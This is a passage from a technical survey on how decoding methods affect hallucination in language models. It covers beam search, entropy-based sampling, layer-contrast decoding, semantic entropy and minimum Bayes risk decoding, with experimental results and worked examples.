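In the broadest recent comparison, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters, many of them instruction-tuned. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and conversations in which the model receives the relevant facts. Greedy decoding and beam search with a width of three both led to less hallucination than sampling on most of the automatic measures. The paper groups these two methods together because both favour probable text, and it gives no figure for the difference between them, so it is stronger evidence against sampling than for search.

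*Look Before You Leap* directly compares greedy decoding with beam search in three instruction-tuned models from 2024. The table gives the score under greedy decoding, then the score with a beam width of five. The TruthfulQA column shows the percentage of truthful answers. The FActScore column shows the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. The other two columns show how closely short answers match the words of an accepted answer.

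| Model | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 63.6 | 47.1 / 44.9 | 25.2 / 24.4 | 54.6 / 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 / 66.9 | 47.0 / 48.2 | 14.9 / 13.7 | 54.4 / 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 / 65.5 | 40.7 / 41.4 | 22.9 / 20.4 | 56.0 / 56.6 |

Beam search had no consistent effect on accuracy. All three models answered more questions truthfully, but only four to six more out of 817, if the full set was used. The biographies, which are the closest match to the usual kind of invented fact, became more accurate in two models and less accurate in the third. Beam search also took about 50% more time per token in the one model where this was measured.

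The results for short factual questions are harder to explain, because beam search lowered all three models' scores on Natural Questions but raised them on TriviaQA. The wording of the answers may be part of the reason. Llama's exact-match rate on TriviaQA rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, while its word-overlap score rose by only 3.9 points. A correct answer with extra words fails an exact match, so beam search may have shortened answers more often than it corrected them.

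In one example from the paper, the model was asked which country in Northern Europe has had the best scores since 2015 on PISA, an international test of school pupils. The accepted answer is Estonia, but both greedy decoding and beam search produced "Finland". If the model gives "Finland" a much higher probability than any other answer, as the models Yeom and colleagues studied often did with wrong answers, keeping five candidates instead of one won't change the result.

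TruthfulQA also provides an indirect test of whether search favours abstention, as in the example of the unknown birthday. A refusal to answer counts as truthful but uninformative, so if beam search had produced many more refusals, the share of informative answers should have fallen. It rose by about one to two percentage points in each model. Under ordinary conditions, then, search doesn't seem to make these models noticeably more likely to abstain.

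Li and colleagues' 2024 results for Llama 2-Chat were slightly more favourable to beam search. The model gave fewer faulty answers with beam search than with greedy decoding in four of five subjects, though most of those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Other recent work uses beam search to judge answers. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) used the texts left in the beam to estimate how uncertain a model was about a short answer. The estimates were better than those from the same number of random samples, partly because 30% to 50% of the random samples were duplicates when answers were very short. In *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), a model answers questions about the facts in an earlier text, and an answer that doesn't match the text suggests that the fact was invented. Beam search usually made this check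 more accurate than greedy decoding did. Neither result shows that beam search makes the original answer more accurate.

A measurement by Fadeeva and colleagues helps explain why search changes so little in short answers. For 23% of trivia questions, ten candidates from beam search accounted for at least 84% of a small base model's total probability. For answers of three tokens or fewer, the share of questions was 30% to 40%. When so few candidates are likely, greedy decoding will often find the most probable answer without search. In Eikema and Aziz's translation tests on unfamiliar text, by contrast, the probability was spread far more thinly across possible translations.

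All the direct comparisons of beam search with greedy decoding that include figures used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chat models. They also provide little evidence about tree search or reward-guided search, in which a program typically scores partial answers with a separate model or a verifier.

### Why the results conflict

In the three main experiments, search moved the output towards text that was highly predictable for the model. In Massarelli and colleagues' experiment, this was often a repetition of earlier text, and the prompt contained a true sentence that the model could repeat. In the CNN/DM experiment, it was a sentence close to the article, and in the medical translation system, it was a phrase from a leaflet. The predictable text was mostly accurate in the first two cases because it came from the input, and false in the third because it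 came from unrelated training text.

Giving a model a source therefore doesn't guarantee that search will help. The source has to keep influencing the probabilities throughout the sentence. In the translation system, it had little influence after the first few tokens when the input came from outside the training domain. The XSum model had learned in training to add details that were not in the source. In the dialogue study by Dziri and colleagues, the model received the relevant facts, but beam search still did no better than greedy decoding.

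The experiments also treat omissions differently. Massarelli and colleagues' main measure excludes sentences that can't be checked, so a vague sentence doesn't lower the score. In captioning, the share of invented objects doesn't penalize a caption for leaving out a real one. A trivia test, however, gives no credit for a missing answer. If search makes a model state fewer uncertain details, search will look better in open text and captions than in question answering. This fits the overall pattern but can't explain all of it, because the CNN/DM summaries became more accurate without becoming less informative.

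Beam width is a less likely explanation. Hallucinations in translation had already risen at a width of 4, yet Massarelli and colleagues found benefits at a width of 15, and Wan and colleagues found them at 10.

Domain shift is the most plausible reason for the reversal, but no experiment isolates it. The translation study reports rates for different beam widths only on unfamiliar text, while Massarelli and colleagues chose prompts about some of the best-known subjects on Wikipedia. They mention that the models produced fewer supported sentences for prompts from random pages, but don't say whether beam search kept its advantage there. Models are most likely to invent facts about obscure subjects like these, so comparing beam widths on such prompts would be particularly useful.

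## Decoding methods that respond to uncertainty

Most decoding rules keep the same setting at every step. Top-p stays at 0.9, or beam width at five, whether the model is completing "The capital of France is" or guessing an architect's birth year. Researchers have proposed many rules that act differently where an invented detail seems likely. Almost all of them choose among candidates the model already gives a reasonable probability, so they should help only when the right fact has more than a negligible probability.

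| Method | What it does | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Factual-nucleus sampling | Samples from fewer tokens later in a sentence | Text checked against Wikipedia |
| REAL sampling | Samples from fewer tokens where an ideal model would be more certain | Text checked against Wikipedia |
| Uncertainty-aware beam search | Lowers the score of uncertain text | Image captions, table descriptions |
| Mutual-information decoding | Penalises generic tokens at high-entropy steps | News summaries |
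| Cross-layer entropy decoding | Favours tokens whose probability rises late in the model | Factual questions, misconceptions |
| Entropy-guided extrapolation | Extends trends across the model's layers | Misconceptions, factual multiple choice, reasoning |
| Monitoring Decoding | Checks the text against a larger model | Factual questions, misconceptions, school maths |
| Reranking and lookahead | Scores candidate summaries for faithfulness | News summaries |
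| Entropy-Tree | Splits the text at high-entropy steps | Maths and science problems |
| Entropy-informed decoding | Widens the search at high-entropy steps | Maths, code and science problems |

### Sampling from fewer tokens

Lee and colleagues reasoned that the beginning of a sentence is seldom false. "Samuel Witwer's father is" makes no claim yet, but the words that follow can make one. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore lowers $p$ as the sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence,

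$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ falls and $\omega$ is a floor. After each full stop, the rule returns to the starting value. With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, it uses 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, 0.35 for the tenth and 0.3 from the twelfth on.

The table shows the effect of each part on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Diversity measures how many different four-token sequences appear in ten continuations of the same prompt, relative to their length.

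| Rule | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Falling p | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Falling p, reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| The same, with a floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| The same, with a floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The falling $p$ produces the whole reduction in errors, while the reset and the floor mostly prevent repetition. With a floor of 0.3, the method's error rate is within about two points of greedy decoding's, but its output is more than a third less diverse than that of ordinary top-p. Further training reduced errors more. In the 530-billion-parameter model, training on Wikipedia with titles added and extra weight on the second half of each sentence lowered errors under top-p from 33.3% to 18.3%, and factual-nucleus sampling then lowered them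 to 14.5%.

The rule sets $p$ from a token's position in the sentence, without using the model's probabilities. If a sentence begins with its fact, as in "Brunel designed the bridge", $p$ is at its highest when the model picks the name. If the architect's birth year is the tenth token, the rule keeps four of the ten equally likely years, and the chance of picking the right year is still 10%.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, tried to separate missing knowledge from harmless variety by estimating how uncertain a better model would be. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open-weight models of different sizes with the same training text. Average entropy falls as the models get larger. A small extra model, with 70 million parameters, learns to extend this curve and estimate the entropy of an infinitely large model. The rule then sets

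$$p=\exp\left(-\frac{H_{\text{model}}-H_{\text{ideal}}}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ controls how strongly it reacts. Suppose the model is choosing among ten equally likely desert animals, and an ideal model would be just as uncertain. The difference is zero, so $p$ is 1 and every animal remains possible. For the architect's birth year, an ideal model would have an entropy of zero. The difference is 2.30, and with $T=1$ the rule sets $p$ to 0.1 and keeps a single year.

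That year is still wrong nine times in ten. Chang and colleagues prove that the rule with $T=1$ excludes every false candidate, but only if the estimate is perfect and the model's most likely tokens are the true ones, in the right proportions. The birth year example fails the second condition. Facts missing from the training text are a further problem, because even an infinitely large model would spread its probability over all the possible dates. A perfect estimate of its entropy would therefore be high for an unknown birthday, just as it is at the start of a story. In practice, the small model stores little information about individual people and learns general patterns, such as that names should have low entropy, so it may lower $p$ anyway.

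In tests on Lee and colleagues' prompts with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, REAL sampling was more factual than top-p at every level of diversity. In a human evaluation of 100 prompts, however, raters judged REAL sampling more factual in 26% of comparisons and top-p in 20.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though they clearly preferred REAL sampling overall. When REAL sampling was combined with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does, raters judged it more factual than top-p in 35.5% of comparisons and less factual in 21.5%.

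The researchers also tried lowering $p$ wherever the model's own entropy was high, without estimating an ideal model's entropy. This worked much worse, as one would expect if high entropy often reflects harmless variety. REAL sampling adds about 11% to decoding time. It needs a family of models for training, although the small model trained on Pythia also helped two models from other families.

### Penalties for uncertain text

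To beam search's usual score, Xiao and Wang added a penalty for the uncertainty of the step itself, whichever token the search takes. Their uncertainty-aware beam search keeps the texts with the highest values of

$$\ln P(y\mid x)-\lambda\,u(y\mid x)$$

where $u$ adds up the uncertainty over the steps of text $y$. In the Bank of Canada example, "raise" costs 0.51 nats in ordinary beam search. If $u$ is the total entropy and $\lambda$ is 1, it costs another 0.90. This strengthens the tendency that made beam search return "I don't know" in the example of the unknown birthday.

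The table shows how captions from the BUTD system changed when the penalty covered only epistemic uncertainty (disagreement among the models in an ensemble) or only aleatoric uncertainty (the average spread within each model's predictions). The two types of uncertainty have different scales, so their penalty weights are not comparable.

| Penalty | Objects named | Share invented | Generic captions |
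|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, λ = 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

The figures imply that the strongest epistemic penalty removed about 170 of 400 invented objects, along with about 670 real ones. The aleatoric penalty did far more damage, making more than a quarter of the captions generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Here the search produced something close to an abstention, but it was false because there was an image.

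The results for descriptions of Wikipedia tables were weaker. A small epistemic penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. With 100 sentences per setting, the gain in faithfulness could be chance. Doubling the penalty lowered faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%. The penalty sometimes improved a sentence by shortening it. The original system wrote that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor", and the penalty removed that phrase. In other sentences it removed correct details. The method also requires an ensemble of models, and the five used in these experiments took about five times the computation of one.

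van der Poel and colleagues changed the score only at high-entropy steps. They suspected that an uncertain summarisation model falls back on words that are common in general, whatever the article says. Their method subtracts the probability that a separate language model, which has not seen the article, gives the same token:

$$\ln p(y\mid \text{summary so far},x)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H\ge\tau\}\,\ln p(y\mid \text{summary so far})$$

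Here $x$ is the article, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the entropy $H$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. When the indicator is 1 and $\lambda=1$, the score is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the article raises the token's probability.

Suppose a model is summarising an article about a Green Party councillor. When it reaches the party's name, it gives "Labour" a probability of 0.3 and "Green" 0.2, while a language model without the article gives them 0.3 and 0.02. Ordinary scoring selects "Labour". Mutual information scoring gives "Labour" ln(0.3/0.3) = 0 and "Green" ln(0.2/0.02) = 2.30, so it selects "Green". If the article never mentions the party, the two models should give similar probabilities, so every candidate scores close to zero and the choice is nearly arbitrary.

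On XSum, the method hardly changed BART's summaries. One automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For a weaker model, the first score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first score more because its scoring model was trained on XSum, while the second score's model was trained on CNN/DM. They acknowledge that no human graders checked the summaries.

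The method did penalise the start of unsupported passages more when the researchers used it to score human-written summaries. With BART, the average score fell by 0.13 there, compared with 0.07 at supported tokens. A shift that small will seldom change which token is selected.

### Contrasts between layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers (32 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model) and computes the next token's probabilities from the last layer's output. Researchers can compute provisional probabilities from an earlier layer in the same way. The probabilities of function words often stop changing by the middle layers, while those of names and dates keep changing until the last layer.

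DoLa, a method from 2023, uses this difference. At each step it finds the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and it scores each plausible token by

$$\ln P_{\text{final}}(v)-\ln P_{\text{earlier}}(v)$$

A token therefore gains if its probability rises late. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, object that one earlier layer cannot suit every candidate, because their probabilities rise at different points. Their method follows each candidate $v$ across a set of higher layers:

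$$q_l(v)=\frac{P_l(v)}{\sum_i P_i(v)},\qquad E(v)=-\sum_l q_l(v)\ln q_l(v)$$

It then multiplies the candidate's final probability by $e^{-\lambda E(v)}$. (The paper's formula for $E$ omits the minus sign, but the method needs that sign to work as described.) This cross-layer entropy measures how evenly one candidate's probability spreads across the layers, rather than uncertainty about the next token, as its name might suggest. A late jump in the candidate's probability gives a low value.

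Suppose token A has a probability of 0.40 in each of four layers, while token B has 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and finally 0.35. Their cross-layer entropies are 1.39 and 0.50. With $\lambda=1$, A's score becomes 0.10 and B's becomes 0.21, so B ranks higher.

With Llama 2-Chat 7B, the method raised exact matches from 44.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA and from 21.8% to 24.0% on Natural Questions, compared with greedy decoding. Text generation was 8% slower. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 58.4% to 66.7%, according to an automatic judge.

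*Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) changes DoLa in two other ways. It chooses the earlier layer by its next-token entropy, and it extrapolates token probabilities past the model's last layer. If a leading token's probability has risen or fallen steadily over the final layers, the method fits a straight line to the trend and estimates the probability about five layers further on. In the paper's illustration, "Florida" has the highest probability at the last layer, but the probability of "Arizona", the right answer, is still rising.

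The gains from extrapolation over DoLa were mostly small. On a test of picking the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 points across four sizes of LLaMA. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the smallest model picked the best answer 25.6% of the time normally, 32.2% with DoLa and 36.1% with extrapolation. The 33-billion-parameter model got worse, falling from 31.7% normally to 30.5% with DoLa and 29.9% with extrapolation.

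The method also requires choosing the layer to suit the type of question. Das and colleagues used the lowest-entropy layer for TruthfulQA and the highest-entropy layer for everything else. Using the highest-entropy layer on TruthfulQA lowered the smallest model's score from 36.1% to 30.2%, below DoLa's. They did not measure accuracy on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, which are closer to testing for the usual kind of invented fact.

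Even DoLa's benefit on such questions is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that it raised Llama 2-Chat 7B's scores by just under one point on both sets. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) found in *Monitoring Decoding* that DoLa lowered the same model's scores by 0.3 points on TriviaQA and 2.9 on Natural Questions. With two other models, it did worse than greedy decoding in three of four comparisons, once by 7.7 points. Gains of one or two points in this literature may depend on the prompts, grading and settings.

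### Checking the text during generation

Monitoring Decoding, the method that Chang, Cao and Lin propose, can catch errors that a model makes with confidence, because it looks for disagreement with a larger model. After every few tokens, the larger model computes the probability it would have given each of them. The score of a stretch of $m$ tokens is

$$r=\sum_{s=1}^{m}w_s\,\frac{p^{*}(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

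where $p^*$ comes from the larger model, $p$ from the smaller one, and the weights $w_s$ decline for later tokens. If the smaller model gave "1923" a probability of 0.9 and the larger one gave it 0.05, the ratio is only 0.06. When the score is too low, the program discards the stretch and rewrites it with a small tree search. It tries the smaller model's two likeliest tokens at each position and keeps the versions with the highest scores.

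The table gives the score under greedy decoding, then with Monitoring Decoding. The TruthfulQA column shows the percentage of answers that are truthful, and the other columns show the percentage that contain an accepted answer.

| Smaller model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 64.8 / 72.1 | 36.6 / 40.5 | 38.2 / 44.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 / 80.8 | 39.6 / 47.4 | 43.6 / 47.1 |
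| Gemma 2 2B | 54.0 / 64.6 | 23.0 / 31.0 | 45.5 / 54.7 |

These gains on factual questions are much larger than those from the layer methods. But the paper gives no scores for the larger models alone, which had 70 billion parameters in the Llama tests and 27 billion in the Gemma test. Anyone who can run the larger model could let it answer instead, and it might well do better. Monitoring Decoding took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, although the paper's throughput figures imply a factor of only 2.7.

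A weakness of the ratio is that it can favor a token to which both models assign low probability. During the rewriting, a token with probability 0.01 under the smaller model and 0.05 under the larger one scores 5, while a token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.67, so the search ranks the first token higher.

Wan and colleagues checked summaries with automatic measures of faithfulness instead of a second model's probabilities. Their reranking method generates ten summaries with beam search and returns the one with the best combined score on several measures. They found that a wider beam adds more faithful candidates but makes the top candidate only slightly more faithful, so ordinary beam search often doesn't choose the most faithful summary it produces.

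Lookahead applies the check during generation. For each candidate token, the program finishes the summary greedily and adds a weighted faithfulness score to the log-probability:

$$\ln P(y_{1:t}\mid x)+w\cdot h(\text{finished summary},x)$$

In the paper's example, the model scores the word "World" above "British", but "World" would lead to an unfaithful summary. The check on the finished summaries changes the choice to "British".

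Both methods improved faithfulness on XSum and CNN/DM. The automatic scores are partly circular, because the methods select summaries using some of the same measures, but human graders also found an improvement. Finishing a summary for every candidate is slow, so Wan and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the resulting summaries with greedy decoding, which cut the time to as little as a sixth. None of this applies directly to questions a model answers from memory, because there is no source text to check the answers against.

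### Branching at high-entropy steps

The two methods from 2026 use entropy to decide where to explore. Entropy-Tree, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), samples normally until it reaches a step with high entropy. It then checks whether the most likely token attends strongly to some earlier token, which the researchers take as a sign of importance. If so, it follows several of the most likely tokens as separate branches. It stops splitting at 20 branches and lets each one finish.

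The researchers tested it on maths and science problems by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is right. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, pass@20 on 500 maths problems rose from 80.6% for independent samples to 83.4%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it fell from 88.4% to 85.6%. Branching at random did worse than branching at high-entropy steps, so high-entropy steps seem to be useful places to explore in reasoning.

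Pass@10 would be a misleading measure for invented facts. If a model gives equal probability to ten birth years, one of them correct, switching from ten independent samples to a tree search that follows all ten years would raise pass@10 from 65% to 100%. A user who wants one answer would still have only a 10% chance of getting the right one. In maths, a student or a program can often check which answer works, but checking a birth year requires another source.

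Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, vary the amount of search in a similar way but return a single text. With a maximum width of $B$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of continuations the program tries at a step is

$$\max\left(1,\left\lfloor B\,\frac{H}{\ln V}\right\rfloor\right)$$

so it follows one token when the entropy is low and up to $B$ when the entropy is high. For models behind an API that hides the probabilities, the program can estimate the entropy from repeated samples. Evans and colleagues report better accuracy for the same amount of search than fixed-width beam search gives, in mathematical reasoning, code and scientific questions.

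The formula widens the search only slightly when the model is uncertain about a single fact. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a maximum width of five, ten equally likely birth years give a width of 5 × 2.30/10.37 = 1.1, so the program follows only one year. It would take about 64 equally likely options for the program to follow two.

More fundamentally, the method searches for probable text, which may be false. Evans and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that it finds continuations with higher probability than a search of fixed width does with the same computation. In the railway bridge example, the false answer "Isambard Kingdom Brunel" had the highest total probability, so a more efficient search would find it with less computation.

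### When the right fact has little probability

Wu and colleagues state that decoding methods cannot add knowledge to a model. Their formula also limits how much the method can correct. If the method compares 16 layers, $e^{-\lambda E}$ lies between $16^{-\lambda}$ and 1. On factual questions they set $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 0.5, so the right token can gain at most a factor of two to four on a wrong one, depending on $\lambda$. A right answer with probability 0.2 could overtake a wrong one at 0.5, but a right answer at 0.01 could not.

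The results fit this limit. The cross-layer method gained eight points on TruthfulQA, where a model has often learned both the misconception and the truth, but only two or three on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Monitoring Decoding gained four to eleven points on those two sets by using a model with about ten times as many parameters. But the right token still has to be among the candidates that the smaller model supplies. If ten birth years are equally likely and the smaller model supplies two, the right one is included one time in five.

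That comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers graded answers differently. A direct test would group questions by how much probability the right answer had beforehand and measure the gain in each group. Yeom and colleagues found that this probability was low for most questions the model got wrong, which leaves these methods little room to correct those answers.

When a model lacks a fact, the best answer is to abstain, and favouring factual-looking tokens can make it abstain less often. The cross-layer method cut Llama 2-Chat 7B's refusals on TruthfulQA from 20.3% to 5.5%. Wu and colleagues count this as an improvement, and false answers also became rarer in that model. In Qwen2 7B, however, refusals fell from 34% to 9% and false answers rose from 26% to 29%.

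Some examples in the DoLa paper show how extra detail creates new errors. Asked what happens to a carp that swims up the waterfall on the Yellow River, the Llama model first replied "I have no comment". With DoLa's cross-layer method, it said that the fish would probably die from a drop in water pressure at the top, which sounds invented. Asked about Richard Nixon's remark "I am not a crook", the model gave no date with greedy decoding. With DoLa, it dated the remark to 1977, after Nixon had left office, yet the paper lists this answer as free of hallucination.

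It is also unclear how much these methods would help current chat models. Most of the tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and small models tended to gain the most. The cross-layer method increased truthful answers by 8.4 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but by 5.5 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Users of hosted models cannot apply the layer methods because the companies do not give access to the layers.

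## Comparing several answers before giving one

A single decoded answer shows only one of the dates the model might have produced. A program can find some of the others by generating several answers to the same question. If the model has learned the architect's birth year, the answers should agree, and if its probability is spread over ten years, they should differ. The program can compare the answers to measure uncertainty, choose an answer or decide not to answer.

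### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find "confabulations", which are wrong claims that change arbitrarily from one random sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

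The calculation has three steps:

1. The program samples several answers at a temperature of 1. Most of the experiments used ten.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. It adds up the probability of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes the entropy over the groups.

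$$SE=-\sum_{c}P(c)\ln P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the rescaled probability of group $c$. If a company hides its model's probabilities, the program can use the share of answers in each group instead, which worked about equally well.

Suppose ten answers about a man's birthday all give 3 July in different wordings, such as "July 3rd" and "He was born on 3 July". The entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30, but the semantic entropy is zero because the answers have the same meaning and form one group. If the answers give ten different dates, both entropies are 2.30. If seven give 3 July and the other three each give a different date, the semantic entropy is 0.94.

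Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight chat models on five question sets. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Accuracy also rose when the models declined to answer the questions with the highest semantic entropy.

The grouping can be too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the program counted them as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

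Long texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a biography again may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer and answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it required 18 extra answers per claim.

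### Errors that every answer repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that appears in every answer, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a false answer, as it does in some confident errors about facts it has learned, there is about a 90% chance that all ten of ten samples will repeat it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors for which 15 random samples all matched the greedy answer. On these errors, semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, because semantic entropy is zero when all the answers have the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but about as many or slightly more of the repeated ones. Disagreement between samples would therefore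 catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Results for a more recent model, GPT-5.4, were also poor. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals of hallucination, and the table gives the AUROC for three of them. Graded similarity is an entropy computed from how similar the answers are, without sorting them into groups. Token uncertainty combines the average uncertainty at the tokens with how much it varies across answers.

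| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous factual questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Multi-step questions on Wikipedia | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated queries. However, Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical similarity score instead of testing whether each implied the other, so two answers that differed only in a number could be put in the same group. This probably happened with the summaries and cheques, where graded similarity worked much better on the same answers. On the knowledge questions, graded similarity was hardly better than chance, so the model probably did repeat its errors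 there.

Token uncertainty helped with the knowledge questions, but it has a similar weakness. Of the hallucinations where the answers formed one group, 21% to 56% had lower token uncertainty than the median query without a hallucination.

When a model reasons before answering, the errors it still makes may be more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. The models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of their answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. These were maths and multiple-choice problems, so the result may not apply to recalling names and dates.

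A second model can reveal some errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the comparison to choose an answer. The program samples $n$ candidates and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the whole set:

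$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s_i}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(s_i,s_j)$$

where $u$ is a measure of similarity. The name comes from decision theory. The method treats every sample as a possible right answer and picks the candidate with the lowest expected loss.

In the railway bridge example, beam search returned "Isambard Kingdom Brunel" because the true answer's probability was split among many phrasings. Suppose ten samples include six phrasings of the true answer, one "Brunel" and three unrelated answers. Any two phrasings of the true answer have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The phrasings of the true answer raise each other's scores, so each scores (1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1)/10 = 0.54, while "Brunel" scores 0.19.

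Müller and Sennrich trained a translation system on German medical text and tested minimum Bayes risk decoding on other domains, where wider beams had made hallucinations more common. With 100 samples, the method produced better translations than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains, and it reduced hallucinations. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it had almost no overlap with the human version, so a good translation with one invented date would not count. On medical text, the method approached beam search's quality but didn't exceed it.

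Beam search and minimum Bayes risk decoding differed most when Müller and Sennrich corrupted the training data with examples that copied the source sentence instead of translating it. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search copied the source in around half of its outputs, and minimum Bayes risk decoding did so in under 10%. Beam search favours the copy because, like the Brunel answer, it has one fixed form, while real translations vary. The copy is an outlier among random samples, so minimum Bayes risk decoding is less likely to choose it.

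The similarity measure matters a great deal when comparing factual answers. "The architect was born in 1923" and "The architect was born in 1931" share five of their six words, so their word-overlap score is 0.83. Ten such sentences with ten different years would show strong agreement by this measure, but semantic entropy would put them in ten groups.

This could affect a system that Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*. Meta uses the system for work such as privacy compliance. Its similarity score typically weights overall meaning at 0.6 and word overlap at 0.4. The system abstains if the best candidate's average similarity falls below a threshold such as 0.75. The two sentences about the architect would pass even if their similarity in meaning were only 0.7.

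Fang and colleagues also show why more samples from one model add little. If $K$ models each give $M$ answers, and the errors of answers from the same model have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent answers is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{KM}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

If four models give four answers each, and answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the 16 answers are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones. Taking more answers from the same four models could not raise this above 8. In one example, accounting for the correlation raises the estimated chance of accepting a hallucination from about one in 100 million to one in 10,000. That estimate still assumes that different models err independently, which is doubtful for common misconceptions.

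### Beam search as a source of answers to compare

Beam search can also supply the answers for a comparison, and its candidates are always distinct, unlike random samples. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each candidate by its probability and measure how much the candidates differ from the model's answer $y$:

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,\bigl(1-s(b_i,y)\bigr),\qquad w_i=\frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

where $b_i$ is a candidate and $s$ is its similarity to the answer, from 0 to 1. In the railway bridge example, beam search returned "Brunel", with a probability of 0.086, over the true answer, with 0.075. If the two have a similarity of zero, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.47, a clear warning about the answer that the same search selected.

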